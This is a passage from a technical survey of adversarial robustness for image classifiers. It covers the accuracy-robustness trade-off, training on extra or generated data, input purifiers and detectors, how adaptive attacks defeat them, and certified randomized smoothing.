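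Tsipras and colleagues found something similar with real images when they trained linear classifiers to distinguish handwritten 5s from 7s. Standard training gave weight even to pixels that barely correlated with the label, while adversarial training gave none to pixels below a certain correlation. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training at 8/255 lowered the clean accuracy of a small ResNet from 92.2% to 79.6% and gave 41.9% robust accuracy. Including clean images in every batch raised clean accuracy to 84.7% but lowered robust accuracy to 37.6%. The absence of clean images in training therefore doesn't fully explain the drop in clean accuracy.

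### Features that are predictive but fragile

The theorem matters little unless real pictures have something like the weak features. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) looked for them. It defines a feature as any function f that turns a picture into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. For a task with labels +1 and −1, a feature's usefulness is the average of y·f(x). Its usefulness under attack is the average of the lowest y·f(x + δ) an attacker can produce within the budget. In the example above, the strong feature has a usefulness of 0.90 on clean pictures and 0.84 under attack, while a weak one has 0.03 and −0.03. A fragile feature, which Ilyas and colleagues call non-robust, is useful on clean pictures but not under attack.

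Their main experiment used a training set that looks mislabelled. For each CIFAR-10 picture they chose a random class, say "ship" for a picture of a dog. They perturbed the picture slightly until a standard network classified it as a ship, then labelled it "ship", though a person would still see a dog. They trained a new network on these pictures alone and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled ones. It got 63.3% right, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for normal training.

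The perturbations must therefore contain patterns that real ships have, or the network could not have learned to recognise ships from them. But the perturbations might also slightly alter robust features, and the network could have learned from those. To address this objection, Ilyas and colleagues ran a second version of the experiment in which they gave all pictures of one class the same wrong label, so that every dog became, for instance, a "ship". A network that relied on the visible features would now call real dogs ships and fail the test, yet accuracy was still 43.7%. On a simplified version of ImageNet with a few broad classes, accuracy was 87.9% in the first experiment and 64.4% in the second.

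This account also explains why perturbations computed for one network often fool another, because networks trained on similar pictures learn similar fragile features. When Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the mislabelled pictures, the original network's perturbations most often fooled the architectures that had learned most from those pictures.

Fragile features don't explain every adversarial example. Ilyas and colleagues point out that Preetum Nakkiran constructed perturbations from which a network can't learn anything useful. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases "adversarial bugs", meaning blind spots in a particular set of weights. Removing a bug need not reduce accuracy, whereas giving up a fragile feature discards real information.

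Even that loss may not matter if other features carry the same information. Ilyas and colleagues describe a task with fragile features in which a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust classifier exists, and adversarial training finds it although standard training does not. Their experiments show that networks use fragile features, but they don't show that high accuracy requires them.

### Classes that lie far apart

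Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, argue that robustness does not inherently reduce accuracy on ordinary image collections. They measured the ℓ∞ distance between pictures of different classes. An attacker who can change each pixel value by at most ε can make two pictures identical only if they lie within 2ε of each other.

| Image collection | Budget ε | 2ε | Smallest distance between classes |
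|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.737 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.212 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.094 |
| ImageNet, broad classes | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.180 |

These distances are between training pictures; those from test pictures to training pictures are slightly larger. For the last two collections, Yang and colleagues first removed a few duplicate or very noisy pictures. In CIFAR-10, any two pictures from different classes differ by at least 54 brightness steps in at least one value, while an attacker who may alter both pictures can close a gap of at most 16 steps.

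They then proved that if all possible members of different classes are at least 2r apart, a classifier exists that makes no errors under any perturbation up to size r. This classifier assigns each input to the class with the nearest possible member. A perturbed cat image is within r of the original, and every dog image is at least 2r from the original, so every dog image is at least r from the perturbed cat. For CIFAR-10, r would be 0.106, more than three times the usual perturbation limit.

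Yang and colleagues reply directly to Tsipras and colleagues. The bell curves in the constructed task have unlimited tails, so the two classes overlap and the proof that a perfect classifier exists doesn't apply. The bound also requires a perturbation budget of at least 2η, which is enough to shift one class's weak features onto the other's. They argue that real budgets are far smaller than the distance between classes.

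This reply is weaker than it looks, because the constructed task would pass the same distance test. Suppose we draw 50,000 examples from it, with 10,000 weak features as before. Two examples with opposite labels differ by only 0.06 on average in any one weak feature, but noise makes a few features differ by much more. The closest pair with opposite labels would be about 4 apart, far more than the 0.12 that the attacker's budget requires. Yet no classifier can be both 99% accurate and robust on new examples from this task. The test is easy to pass because a large difference in a single value is enough to make two examples far apart in ℓ∞ distance. Even two photographs of the same cat would probably be far enough apart.

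The proof requires the distance to every possible cat and dog, not just to those in a data set. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements don't guarantee perfect accuracy on all pictures, but they expect high accuracy and robustness on the test sets because close pairs are too rare to appear there. However, a sample of the constructed task would also lack close pairs. The measurements rule out only one cause of the lost accuracy, pictures of different classes that an attacker can make identical.

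### Too little data

A robust classifier may exist and still be hard to learn. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) studies a task in which every feature is equally informative. An example with label y has d features with means yθ₁, …, yθ_d and independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ. The learner has to estimate the θs from examples.

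Let d be 10,000, every θ be +1 or −1, and σ be 5. The simplest method multiplies each training example by its label and uses the average as the weights w. With one training example, each weight is the correct ±1 plus noise of size 5. When the classifier adds 10,000 products of weights and features, most of this noise cancels, and clean accuracy is over 99.9%.

An attacker can lower the score by ε‖w‖₁, which is ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values, so the noise in the weights doesn't cancel. With one training example, the weights have an average absolute value of about 4.1. At ε = 0.5 the attacker can therefore lower an average score of 10,000 by about 20,000, and robust accuracy is close to zero. Averaging ten examples reduces the noise, and the average absolute value falls to 1.5. The attacker can then lower the score by only about 7,500, and robust accuracy rises above 99%.

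Schmidt and colleagues proved that this need for more examples doesn't depend on the method. When σ grows in proportion to the fourth root of d, one example is enough for 99% clean accuracy, but any learning algorithm needs at least about ε²√d/log d examples for useful robust accuracy. Simple averaging achieves it with about ε²√d examples. Enough data therefore removes the conflict between robustness and accuracy completely in this task, unlike in the task of Tsipras and colleagues.

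They also suggest why handwritten digits are so much easier to defend than CIFAR-10. Most pixels in a digit are nearly black or nearly white, so rounding each pixel to black or white erases a small perturbation. In a version of their task with two-valued features, a classifier that rounds its inputs needs no more examples for robustness than for clean accuracy. Adding this rounding step to a network for digits gave nearly the best robustness known at the time for ε = 0.1.

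CIFAR-10 networks show signs of a data shortage. In experiments by Yang and colleagues, an adversarially trained network classified 99.8% of the training pictures correctly when they were clean and 93.5% when they were attacked. On new pictures, it scored 83.5% clean and 43.5% under attack. A standard network got 93.8% of new clean pictures right, so the loss of about 10 points in clean accuracy appeared only on pictures outside the training set. This fits the data explanation, but the loss could also arise if adversarial training removes fragile features that help with new pictures, since a network with enough weights can still memorise its training pictures without them.

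The results of Schmidt and colleagues explain low robust accuracy better than they explain the loss of clean accuracy. That loss seems odd, because adversarial training adds correctly labelled examples to the training set. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2020) shows how it can happen in linear regression when several solutions fit the training data and the training method picks the one with the smallest weights.

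Suppose the true rule is y = x₁ + x₃, and the only training example is (0, 0, 1) with target 1. The smallest weights that fit it are (0, 0, 1). If we add the example (1, 1, 0), whose correct target is also 1, the first two weights must add up to 1, and the smallest such weights are ½ each. The weight on x₁ is now closer to its true value of 1, but the weight on x₂, which is irrelevant, has moved away from 0. If x₁ has variance 1 and x₂ has variance 9, the average squared error rises from 1 to ¼ × 1 + ¼ × 9 = 2.5. A third example, (0, 1, 0) with target 0, would set all the weights to their true values and reduce the error to zero.

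In this setting, the true rule is perfectly accurate and robust. Accuracy falls because the extra examples determine some parts of the rule but make the training method's estimates of other parts worse. Raghunathan and colleagues found that adversarial training on CIFAR-10 reduces accuracy less as the number of labelled training images grows, as this account predicts.

### Unlabelled and artificial pictures

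If a shortage of data causes part of the loss of accuracy, extra pictures should reduce it, and they may not need labels. Robustness mainly requires a network to give the same answer for a picture and its perturbed copies, and checking that requires no label. Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, developed a method called robust self-training. They first train a standard network on the labelled pictures. They then use that network, which is accurate but not robust, to label a large set of new pictures, and train a second network adversarially on both sets.

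They proved that, for Schmidt and colleagues' task, this method needs only as many labels as ordinary accuracy does, and the additional examples can all be unlabelled. But if only half of the unlabelled examples belong to the task, the method needs twice as many relevant ones, and so four times as many unlabelled examples in total.

For CIFAR-10, Carmon and colleagues selected 500,000 pictures from the much larger collection that CIFAR-10 came from. Raghunathan and colleagues used the same pictures to measure the effect on clean accuracy. The attack is PGD with 20 steps at 8/255.

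| Training | Extra pictures | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | None | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| Standard | 500,000 | 96.4% | 0.3% |
| PGD | None | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| PGD | 500,000 | 91.8% | 58.5% |
| TRADES | None | 84.0% | 55.4% |
| TRADES | 500,000 | 89.7% | 63.1% |

Both kinds of accuracy rise, which varying the balance within TRADES can't achieve. But the extra pictures help the standard network too, so a fair comparison uses networks trained on the same pictures. On that comparison, the accuracy cost falls by about 40% for both methods, from 7.9 to 4.6 points for PGD training and from 11.2 to 6.7 for TRADES. Raghunathan and colleagues proved that self-training removes the cost completely in linear regression, given noiseless targets and unlimited unlabelled data, but some of the cost remains for a deep network trained with half a million extra pictures.

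Carmon and colleagues tested whether labels matter by hiding the labels on 531,000 extra house-number pictures. Self-training on these pictures raised robust accuracy by 4 to 10 points, and restoring the true labels added at most one more point.

The choice of extra pictures matters as well as their number. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020) found that increasing the number from 200,000 to 500,000 raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 1.83 points. Selecting the 500,000 with a different classifier added 0.71 points over the set that Carmon and colleagues used. Any collection has a limited number of suitable pictures, so the more a researcher takes, the less likely the pictures are to show a CIFAR-10 class.

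Image generators get around this limit. *New Paradigm of Adversarial Training* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) attributes most of the recent progress to extra data and generative models, and reports that methods using neither still typically lose more than 10 points of clean accuracy. But the curves that Bartoldson and colleagues fitted to networks trained on generated images level off near 90% robust accuracy. The most robust CIFAR-10 model also still has 5.9 points less clean accuracy than the best standard model.

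### Where the two cases disagree

Both camps' theorems are correct, but they apply to different tasks. It is not yet known which of these tasks real image classification resembles.

| Cause of the cost | Does an accurate and robust classifier exist? | Would unlimited data remove the cost? |
|---|---|---|
| Only fragile features carry some of the information | No | No |
| Too few training pictures | Yes | Yes |
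| Unsuitable training methods | Yes | Not necessarily |

All three causes could operate at once. A network might lose some accuracy because it was trained on too few pictures and some because it can no longer use fragile features that nothing can replace.

Raghunathan and colleagues argue that an accurate and robust classifier must exist because people are both accurate and robust. Researchers choose perturbation budgets so small that people hardly notice the changes. Tsipras and colleagues answer that networks are more accurate than people on some benchmarks, possibly because they use fragile features that people ignore. Both could be right if robustness is compatible with human-level accuracy but not with the last few points of a standard network's accuracy. In the constructed task, too, robustness conflicts only with accuracy above 95%.

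Perturbations within the usual CIFAR-10 budget can also change what people see, as the altered horse in the study by Bartoldson and colleagues showed. This is consistent with the distances measured by Yang and colleagues, because a perturbed horse can stop looking like a horse without coming close to any real picture of another animal. The benchmark still labels it "horse", so training pushes the network to give that label to something that doesn't look like a horse. That could well reduce accuracy on clean pictures, and more data would not help.

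The most direct test is to measure how the drop in clean accuracy changes as the training set grows, but results differ. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training raised clean accuracy with few training examples, particularly on handwritten digits, and lowered it with many. Raghunathan and colleagues found that the drop on CIFAR-10 shrank with more data. They also describe a proof by Min and colleagues (2020) that could reconcile the two findings. If the perturbations are weak, the drop first grows with the amount of data and then falls to zero. If they are strong enough to change the correct answer, some drop remains however much data there is. Experiments with at most 50,000 real pictures can't show whether the drop on CIFAR-10 eventually reaches zero.

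Training a model to withstand some kinds of perturbation does not reduce its accuracy. Raghunathan and colleagues trained networks to withstand rotations of up to 30 degrees combined with shifts of about a tenth of the picture's width. Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose slightly, from 94.6% to 95.0%, while accuracy under the worst such change rose from 0.2% to 73.9%. A rotated ship is still recognisable as a ship, and learning to recognise it helps with ordinary photographs because people take them from many angles.

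### Changing the training method

Yang and colleagues suspected that existing methods generalise poorly, so they added dropout, an old remedy for overfitting that switches off random parts of a network at each training step. On images of house numbers, adding dropout to TRADES raised clean accuracy from 91.9% to 94.1% and accuracy under ten-step PGD from 54.4% to 62.4%. The gap in clean accuracy between TRADES and standard training was 4.0 points when neither used dropout and 2.6 points when both did. On CIFAR-10, the gap narrowed only from 8.3 to 7.4 points.

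More recently, researchers have looked for specific faults in the training objective. Zhou and Pei (2025), in *Revisiting the Relationship between Adversarial and Clean Training*, argue that adversarial training can discourage a network from learning useful features. Suppose each class can be identified by two features, such as a cat's ears and its tail. Both are visible in 60% of pictures, only the ears in 20%, and only the tail in 20%. A network that recognises only ears gets the tail-only pictures wrong, so under standard training, learning about tails as well can only help.

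Learning a second feature can hurt under adversarial training because the new feature is easy to attack at first, which gives the attacker a new way to fool the network on the 60% of pictures it previously handled using ears. With the values Zhou and Pei choose for their example, learning about tails lowers the clean training error from 0.2 to 0 but raises the error under attack from 0.58 to 0.73. Adversarial training therefore doesn't push the network to start learning the second feature, even if that feature would eventually become robust.

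Their remedy is to let a standard network, which has learned both features, help set the training labels for the robust one. Researchers who have tried similar ideas disagree. Some train the robust network to imitate a standard network's predictions, while others consider those predictions harmful and imitate only larger robust networks. Zhou and Pei explain the conflict by saying that a label has to be both correct and easy enough to learn from, and that each method focuses on one at the expense of the other.

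Wang, Liu and colleagues question whether a picture and its attacked copy should have the same label. They compared four adversarial training methods on CIFAR-10. On more than 80% of test pictures, either all four withstood the attack or all four failed, and all four failed on as many as 40%. Their own method gives the network twenty outputs instead of ten, so that it can put a difficult attacked picture of a cat into a separate "attacked cat" class. A final step converts that label back to "cat".

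They report higher clean and robust accuracy than 18 earlier methods. However, gradients don't pass through the conversion step, and they count this as a further obstacle for attackers. Many defences that relied on hiding gradients later failed, so the important test is an adaptive attack that tries to lower the scores of "cat" and "attacked cat" together. Another possible explanation for the shared failures is that some of these pictures are ambiguous to people as well as networks once an attacker has altered them.

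A third approach sets the perturbation size separately for each training picture. *Robust Alignment* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026), later work by some of the same researchers, identified training pictures so close to the decision boundary that a perturbation of 0.8/255 was enough to change the network's answer. Reducing the perturbations of these pictures from 8/255 to 0.8/255, or to zero, had almost no effect on the network's final robustness, but clean accuracy changed and was best with a small perturbation. Doing the same to the remaining pictures severely weakened the defence. Attacking borderline pictures at full strength therefore seems to lower accuracy without adding protection, and this part of the accuracy loss is avoidable.

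Hou and Liu (2026), in *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, train one network at several budgets and add a small module that adjusts the network to the budget the user enters. The table shows results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with robust accuracy measured by 20-step PGD at 8/255.

| Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.1% | 0.0% |
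| Adversarial training at 8/255 | 84.1% | 43.1% |
| Adversarial training at random budgets | 87.6% | 39.2% |
| Adjustable network, set to no attack | 93.9% | 11.7% |
| Adjustable network, set to 8/255 | 87.4% | 45.2% |

The 93.9% clean accuracy and 45.2% robust accuracy that Hou and Liu emphasise come from different settings, so to get both, the user would have to know in advance whether each picture had been attacked. At a fixed setting of 8/255, the network still improves on ordinary adversarial training by 3.4 points on clean pictures and 2.1 under attack. Its clean accuracy is 7.7 points below the standard network's, compared with 11.0 points for ordinary adversarial training.

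The method works less well on Tiny-ImageNet. With a larger network and the correct budget set each time, it reached 68.5% clean accuracy, compared with 59.8% for adversarial training at 8/255. But its robust accuracy at 8/255 was 21.8%, compared with 39.6%, so on this harder task it regained most of that clean accuracy by giving up robustness.

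## Can a filter or wrapper protect a model that is already trained?

Retraining a model is expensive, and it is impossible for someone who can only use the model through a company's online service, so many defences leave the weights unchanged. Some clean each input before classification, some reject inputs that look suspicious, and some run the classifier many times and combine its answers. A filter can protect against random noise exactly as well as noise training. Most filters have failed against attackers, but one kind of add-on offers provable protection.

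### When a filter equals noise training

Suppose the inputs x follow a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and covariance Σ, a table of how much each pixel varies and how pixels vary together. A linear model w·x, trained on clean data, predicts a target t with the smallest possible average squared error. Gaussian noise ξ with variance σ² then disturbs each pixel, so the system receives only z = x + ξ.

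The best denoiser returns the average of all the clean inputs that could have produced z, weighted by how likely they are. For bell curves this is a matrix multiplication, where I is the identity matrix:

D(z) = Σ(Σ + σ²I)⁻¹z.

Feeding the result to the original model gives w·D(z) = v·z, with

v = (Σ + σ²I)⁻¹Σw.

Noise training instead minimises the average of (u·z − t)² over the weights u. Setting the derivative to zero gives (Σ + σ²I)u = E[zt]. The noise is independent of the target, so E[zt] = E[xt], and E[xt] = Σw because w is the best model for clean inputs. Therefore u = v, so the filtered model and the noise-trained model produce the same output for every input.

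In the earlier example with one input of variance 1 and noise of variance 0.25, the denoiser multiplies each reading by 0.8 and the original model multiplies the result by 1. Their combined slope is 0.8, the same as noise training produced. The filter has the advantage that we can switch it off when we know a reading is clean, which removes the error of 0.04 on clean readings.

The equality depends on the model being linear. If the model squares its input, a noisy reading of 2 becomes 1.6 after denoising and 2.56 after squaring. A flexible model trained on noisy inputs would learn to return 2.76 instead, which is the average square of the clean value, because the clean value is still uncertain, with a variance of 0.2. The denoiser must also be set to the correct noise strength. If the noise variance were 1, the denoiser should multiply the reading by 0.5 instead of 0.8.

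An attacker violates a different assumption, that the disturbance is independent of the input and the model. Someone who knows the filter can compute v as easily as w, and can then lower the score by ε‖v‖₁. If all pixels are independent and vary equally, the denoiser multiplies every pixel by the same factor c. The score and the largest shift the attacker can cause both shrink by that factor, so the attacker needs the same ε as before to change the score's sign. When some pixels vary less than others, the filter shrinks those more, which may weaken the attack. But the attacker can still target the filter and classifier together as a single model.

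### Filters that hid the gradient

Early tests of filters often missed this. JPEG compression, for example, rounds numbers, and a small change in a number usually doesn't change its rounded value. The gradient through the filter is therefore zero almost everywhere, so PGD stalls even though perturbations that fool the system still exist.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from one conference whose papers claimed they could withstand attackers with full knowledge of the model. Seven had gradients that were missing, random, or distorted by a long chain of computation. Attacks that estimated these gradients properly defeated six of the seven completely and the other partially, while staying within the limits set by the original papers.

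One of the seven was a set of filters for ImageNet pictures, including cropping, JPEG compression and methods that rebuild parts of the picture. The strongest filters kept over 60% accuracy in the original tests but 0% in the new ones. PixelDefend, which used a generative model to move each picture towards a more probable one, fell from 46% to 9% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Another defence randomly resized each picture and added a random border. Its creators had considered a stronger attack computationally impossible, but that attack lowered accuracy from 32.8% to zero.

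The two defences that did not hide gradients both used adversarial training, and Athalye and colleagues could not disprove the claims made for either. They also list signs that an attack is failing for the wrong reasons:

- An attack that takes one step does better than one that takes many.
- An attack without access to the weights does better than one with access.
- Random search finds harmful perturbations that the gradient attack missed.
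- A much larger budget does not help the attacker, or an unlimited one still leaves some pictures correctly classified.

The last sign is decisive, because an attacker with no limit could replace the picture altogether.

### Detectors and better-tested defences

A detector only has to reject an attacked picture, not classify it correctly, but Vassilev and colleagues cite work showing that detecting adversarial examples is as difficult as building a classifier that withstands them. In practice, detectors have done no better than filters. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) recounts that Carlini and Wagner evaded ten detectors in early work.

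Researchers responded by testing their own defences against adaptive attacks. Almost no defence papers included such tests in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues then defeated all thirteen of the recent defences they had chosen from leading conferences. They made the selection in advance to represent different ideas and reported every result, so they did not get this outcome by selecting easy targets.

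One of the thirteen was a detector that adds noise to a picture and checks whether the class scores shift more than usual. Its creators reported that it caught 71.4% of attacks on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Standard attacks tend to produce pictures that the classifier labels with unusual confidence or that lie unusually close to the decision boundary, and the detector responded to those peculiarities. Tramèr and colleagues instead searched for perturbations that gave ordinary-looking scores. These fooled the classifier every time, and the detector caught none of them, though it still flagged some clean pictures.

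Another defence blends each picture with several others and averages the classifier's answers. Without blending, the adversarially trained network had 42.5% accuracy under attack. The defence's developers measured about 57% with blending under their own adaptive attack, but a better adaptive attack reduced accuracy to 43.9%. A detector for attacks on speech recognition compares the transcript of part of a recording with the transcript of the whole. With the detector, the perturbation an attacker typically needed rose from 41 to 46, on a scale of 65,536.

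Some defences made adversarial training worse. One deletes pixels at random, reconstructs the picture, and trains the network on the results. Combined with adversarial training, it kept 32% accuracy, while adversarial training alone kept over 40% on the same architecture. The attack used in training also has to work against the filter. Otherwise, the network trains on weak perturbations and learns little from them.

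The attacks that succeeded were usually simpler than those in the original papers, but no single attack worked against all thirteen defences. Tramèr and colleagues therefore think that testing a defence takes human judgement and cannot be automated. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) counted over thirty published defences that later work showed to be ineffective, and tested whether AI agents could break defences. Their best agents broke 75% of 24 defences that teachers had rewritten as exercises, but at most 21% of 51 implementations from real research code. These results are weak evidence of how many defences agents could break now, because the agents tested date from early 2025.

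### Defences that adjust themselves to each input

Some add-ons run an optimisation on each picture, altering either the picture or the model's internal values before the model answers. RobustBench excludes these designs. Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, tested nine of them, each with an attack suited to it. The table shows six of the nine, all tested on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The last two columns compare the defended system with the same model without the add-on.

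| What the defence does | Running time | Accuracy first reported | Accuracy re-measured | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleans the picture with a generative model | 176× | 69.7% | 33.7% | 0.0% |
| Cleans the picture using a learned test of its own | 518× | 51.0% | 3.7% | 0.0% |
| Adds noise and adjusts the picture | 46× | 65.7% | 61.0% | 63.0% |
| Adjusts the picture with the help of other pictures | 407× | 63.8% | 58.4% | 59.4% |
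| Adjusts the picture by a fixed rule | 8× | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% |
| Adds a layer that settles into a stable state | 2× | 57.8% | 52.2% | 53.9% |

All nine papers overstated the robust accuracy of their defenses. The four add-ons at the bottom of the table rely on networks that already had adversarial training. None of them improved those networks, and three made them slightly worse. The most encouraging result is in the first row: a generative model raised robust accuracy from zero to 33.7% without any adversarial training.

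### Purification with diffusion models

A diffusion model is an image generator that learns to remove noise from pictures a little at a time. Starting from pure noise, it can produce a new picture. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, used such models to clean up attacked ones. Their method, DiffPure, first mixes the input x with fresh Gaussian noise n:

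√α · x + √(1 − α) · n,

where α is 1 for no noise and falls towards 0 as the noise increases. The diffusion model then removes the noise step by step, and an ordinary classifier labels the result. Neither the classifier nor the diffusion model needs to have seen an attack.

Too little noise leaves the perturbation in place, and too much destroys the picture's content, so the diffusion model may reconstruct something else. Nie and colleagues proved that adding noise always brings the distribution of attacked pictures closer to that of clean ones. They also proved a limit on how far a purified picture can be from the clean original, but this limit grows with the amount of noise.

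Adding noise brings the clean and attacked pictures closer together but doesn't make them identical. If an attacker changes every value of a CIFAR-10 picture by 8/255 and we add noise with σ = 0.25, the noisy copies of the clean and attacked pictures form two clouds whose centres are 1.74 apart, or seven standard deviations. Anyone who knew the clean picture could almost always tell which cloud a copy came from. The noise therefore hides the perturbation without erasing it, and the diffusion model has to remove it. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) argues that the model does this only to a limited extent, and that the method works mainly because its randomness keeps attackers from finding an effective direction.

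Under AutoAttack, DiffPure at first seemed to beat the best adversarial training by up to 5.4 points on CIFAR-10 and 7.7 on ImageNet. Nie and colleagues had tried to test it using gradients through the whole purification process. Storing every step takes too much memory, so they reconstructed the gradients with a numerical solver. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (Lee and Kim, 2023) found these gradients too inaccurate to be useful. Lee and Kim ran the purifier in fewer, larger steps so they could compute gradients directly, and averaged over the purifier's randomness.

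The table shows how DiffPure's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 depends on the attack. The first four rows come from Lee and Kim, and the fifth from *ADBM* (2024), which uses a slightly different set-up. All five use a budget of 8/255. The last row comes from *TARO* (2026), whose attack has no such budget but makes smooth changes designed to keep the picture looking similar.

| Attack | DiffPure's robust accuracy |
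|---|---|
| Gradient that ignores the purifier's inner workings | 81.5% |
| Gradient from the numerical solver | 74.4% |
| AutoAttack with direct gradients | 63.6% |
| PGD with direct gradients, averaged over the noise | 46.8% |
| Stronger attack in *ADBM* | 45.8% |
| Smooth changes, no limit on the norm | 0.0% |

AutoAttack overstated DiffPure's robust accuracy by almost 17 points. Other purifiers lost even more robust accuracy when attacked with direct gradients. GDMP, which also uses a diffusion model, fell from 75.6% to 24.1%, and DISCO, which doesn't, fell from 47.2% to zero.

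DiffPure still has a robust accuracy of about 46%, roughly what adversarial training achieved in 2017, and it loses less clean accuracy. Huang, Alsinglawi and Al-qudah (2025), in *DBLP*, list a clean accuracy of 92.5% for DiffPure, 3.9 points below the undefended network, whereas the 2017 network scored 87.1%. The best adversarially trained networks now reach about 75% robust accuracy and are no slower than ordinary ones.

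Purifiers' protection depends less on which norm the attack uses. In the same comparison, four networks trained for ℓ∞ attacks kept 64% to 71% accuracy under those attacks, but only 8% to 12% under ℓ1 attacks and 28% to 32% under ℓ2 attacks. DiffPure kept 42% under ℓ∞, 44% under ℓ1 and 61% under ℓ2, so it is much harder to attack when the attacker can choose the norm.

### Why recent findings conflict

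Papers from 2025 and 2026 disagree about whether purification works. Huang and colleagues report 94.8% clean and 58.4% robust accuracy for their own purifier, which takes about 0.2 seconds per picture. They achieved this by training the purifier on perturbations computed against a classifier, which moves part of adversarial training into the filter. They also repeat the common argument that purifiers generalise better to unfamiliar attacks, but that argument is weaker for a purifier that has been trained on attacks.

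In *Keep It Real*, Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tested compression programs as filters on ImageNet. With ordinary JPEG compression, a ResNet-50 had 5% accuracy at 4/255 and 0.2% at 8/255. Two learned compressors that fill in realistic detail, such as plausible leaves on a tree, did much better, with 39.0% and 34.5% at 4/255 and about 21% each at 8/255. With the realism turned down, they kept only 26.7% and 16.3% at 4/255. Räber and colleagues tried several adaptive attacks and believe that the advantage is real and not caused by hidden gradients. But their attacks normally took only ten steps, while Athalye and colleagues used between 100 and 10,000, and the table reports only PGD for the best compressor, so the true accuracies could be much lower.

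Purifiers fare worse in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), where perturbations computed against one purifier succeeded against others 80.4% of the time on average, at a budget of only 4/255. The others included simple filters, compression and diffusion models. The attacker had no access to the target purifier, so keeping a purifier secret, or switching between several at random, may not help much. However, the attacker did have the exact classifier behind the purifier, which a real attacker might not have.

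*Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tested filters on pictures of web-shop pages that AI agents read. JPEG compression and added noise each kept accuracy at about 40% when the attacker did not know about the filter, but accuracy fell to 8.3% with JPEG and 12.1% with noise when the attacker did. The test used only 60 pages, so either figure could be off by several points, but the drop is much larger than that.

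Much of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about what the attacker knows. *Purify Once, Edit Freely* (2026) finds that diffusion purifiers restore much of a classifier's accuracy on ImageNet, but it computed the perturbations against the classifier without accounting for the purifier. The result is relevant to someone cleaning up pictures that an attacker made for another system, but it doesn't show that a purifier protects a system whose design the attacker has studied.

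### A filter with a guarantee

Every result so far depends on how strong the attacks used to test the defence were. Randomized smoothing avoids this problem because its guarantee is a proof, but it works badly with a standard classifier, which can't handle the heavy noise that smoothing adds to the input. *Denoised Smoothing* (Salman, Sun and colleagues, 2020) solves this by putting a denoiser in front of the classifier.

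The same certificate applies because the denoiser and the classifier together count as one classifier. The proof doesn't use gradients, so hidden gradients can't make the guarantee look better than it is.

At an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, smoothing a standard ResNet-50 without a denoiser certified 4% of ImageNet images. With a denoiser trained for the purpose, it certified 33%, or 31% if the denoiser was trained without the classifier's gradients. Because the method needs only the classifier's predictions, the researchers could also apply it to four commercial image-recognition services. The noise-trained ResNet-50 of Cohen and colleagues certified 49% at this radius, so the first denoisers recovered much, but not all, of the benefit of noise training.

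Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, replaced the denoiser with an existing diffusion model and used a much better classifier, which scores 88.6% on clean ImageNet pictures. Both models were ready-made, so no training was needed. Vassilev and colleagues include this combination among the advances in certified robustness.

| σ | Clean accuracy | Accuracy cost, in points | Certified accuracy | Noise-trained ResNet-50 at the same radius |
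|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 82.8% | 5.8 | 71.1% at radius 0.5 | 49% |
| 0.50 | 77.1% | 11.5 | 54.3% at radius 1.0 | 37% |
| 1.00 | 60.0% | 28.6 | 13.1% at radius 3.0 | 12% |

This result is the best counterexample to the claim that robustness has to be designed in from the start. Neither the classifier nor the diffusion model was trained as a defence, yet together they beat networks trained specifically for smoothing. Part of their lead over the ResNet-50 comes from using a larger classifier that was trained on more images. The method still depends on a great deal of noise training, which is how the diffusion model learned to denoise, but that training is done in a separate model that anyone can reuse.

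The system removes the noise in a single step, although diffusion models normally take many. More steps give sharper pictures, but they also invent details that can change what the picture shows. Even with a single step, each vote requires a pass through a diffusion model with 552 million parameters and another through a classifier with 305 million. A useful certificate takes at least thousands of votes per picture, and usually 10,000 or more, while an ordinary classifier needs one pass. This much computation is practical for checking a few important pictures but not for a busy service or a robot.

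The guarantee also covers only small changes. Perturbations within the usual ℓ∞ budget on ImageNet can be twelve times as long as the radius at which the system certifies 71%. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* notes that certified radii are typically smaller than perturbations people can't see. The certificate doesn't show whether an attack beyond the radius will succeed.

### Add-ons for models that are already robust

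Two other methods work after training and take little computation to run, but both need an adversarially trained network to begin with. *MixedNUTS* (Bai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) combines such a network with a standard one. The robust network tends to be more confident when it is right than when it is wrong, even under attack. The method increases this difference by transforming the networks' scores, using only three adjustable numbers. It then averages the two networks' probabilities.

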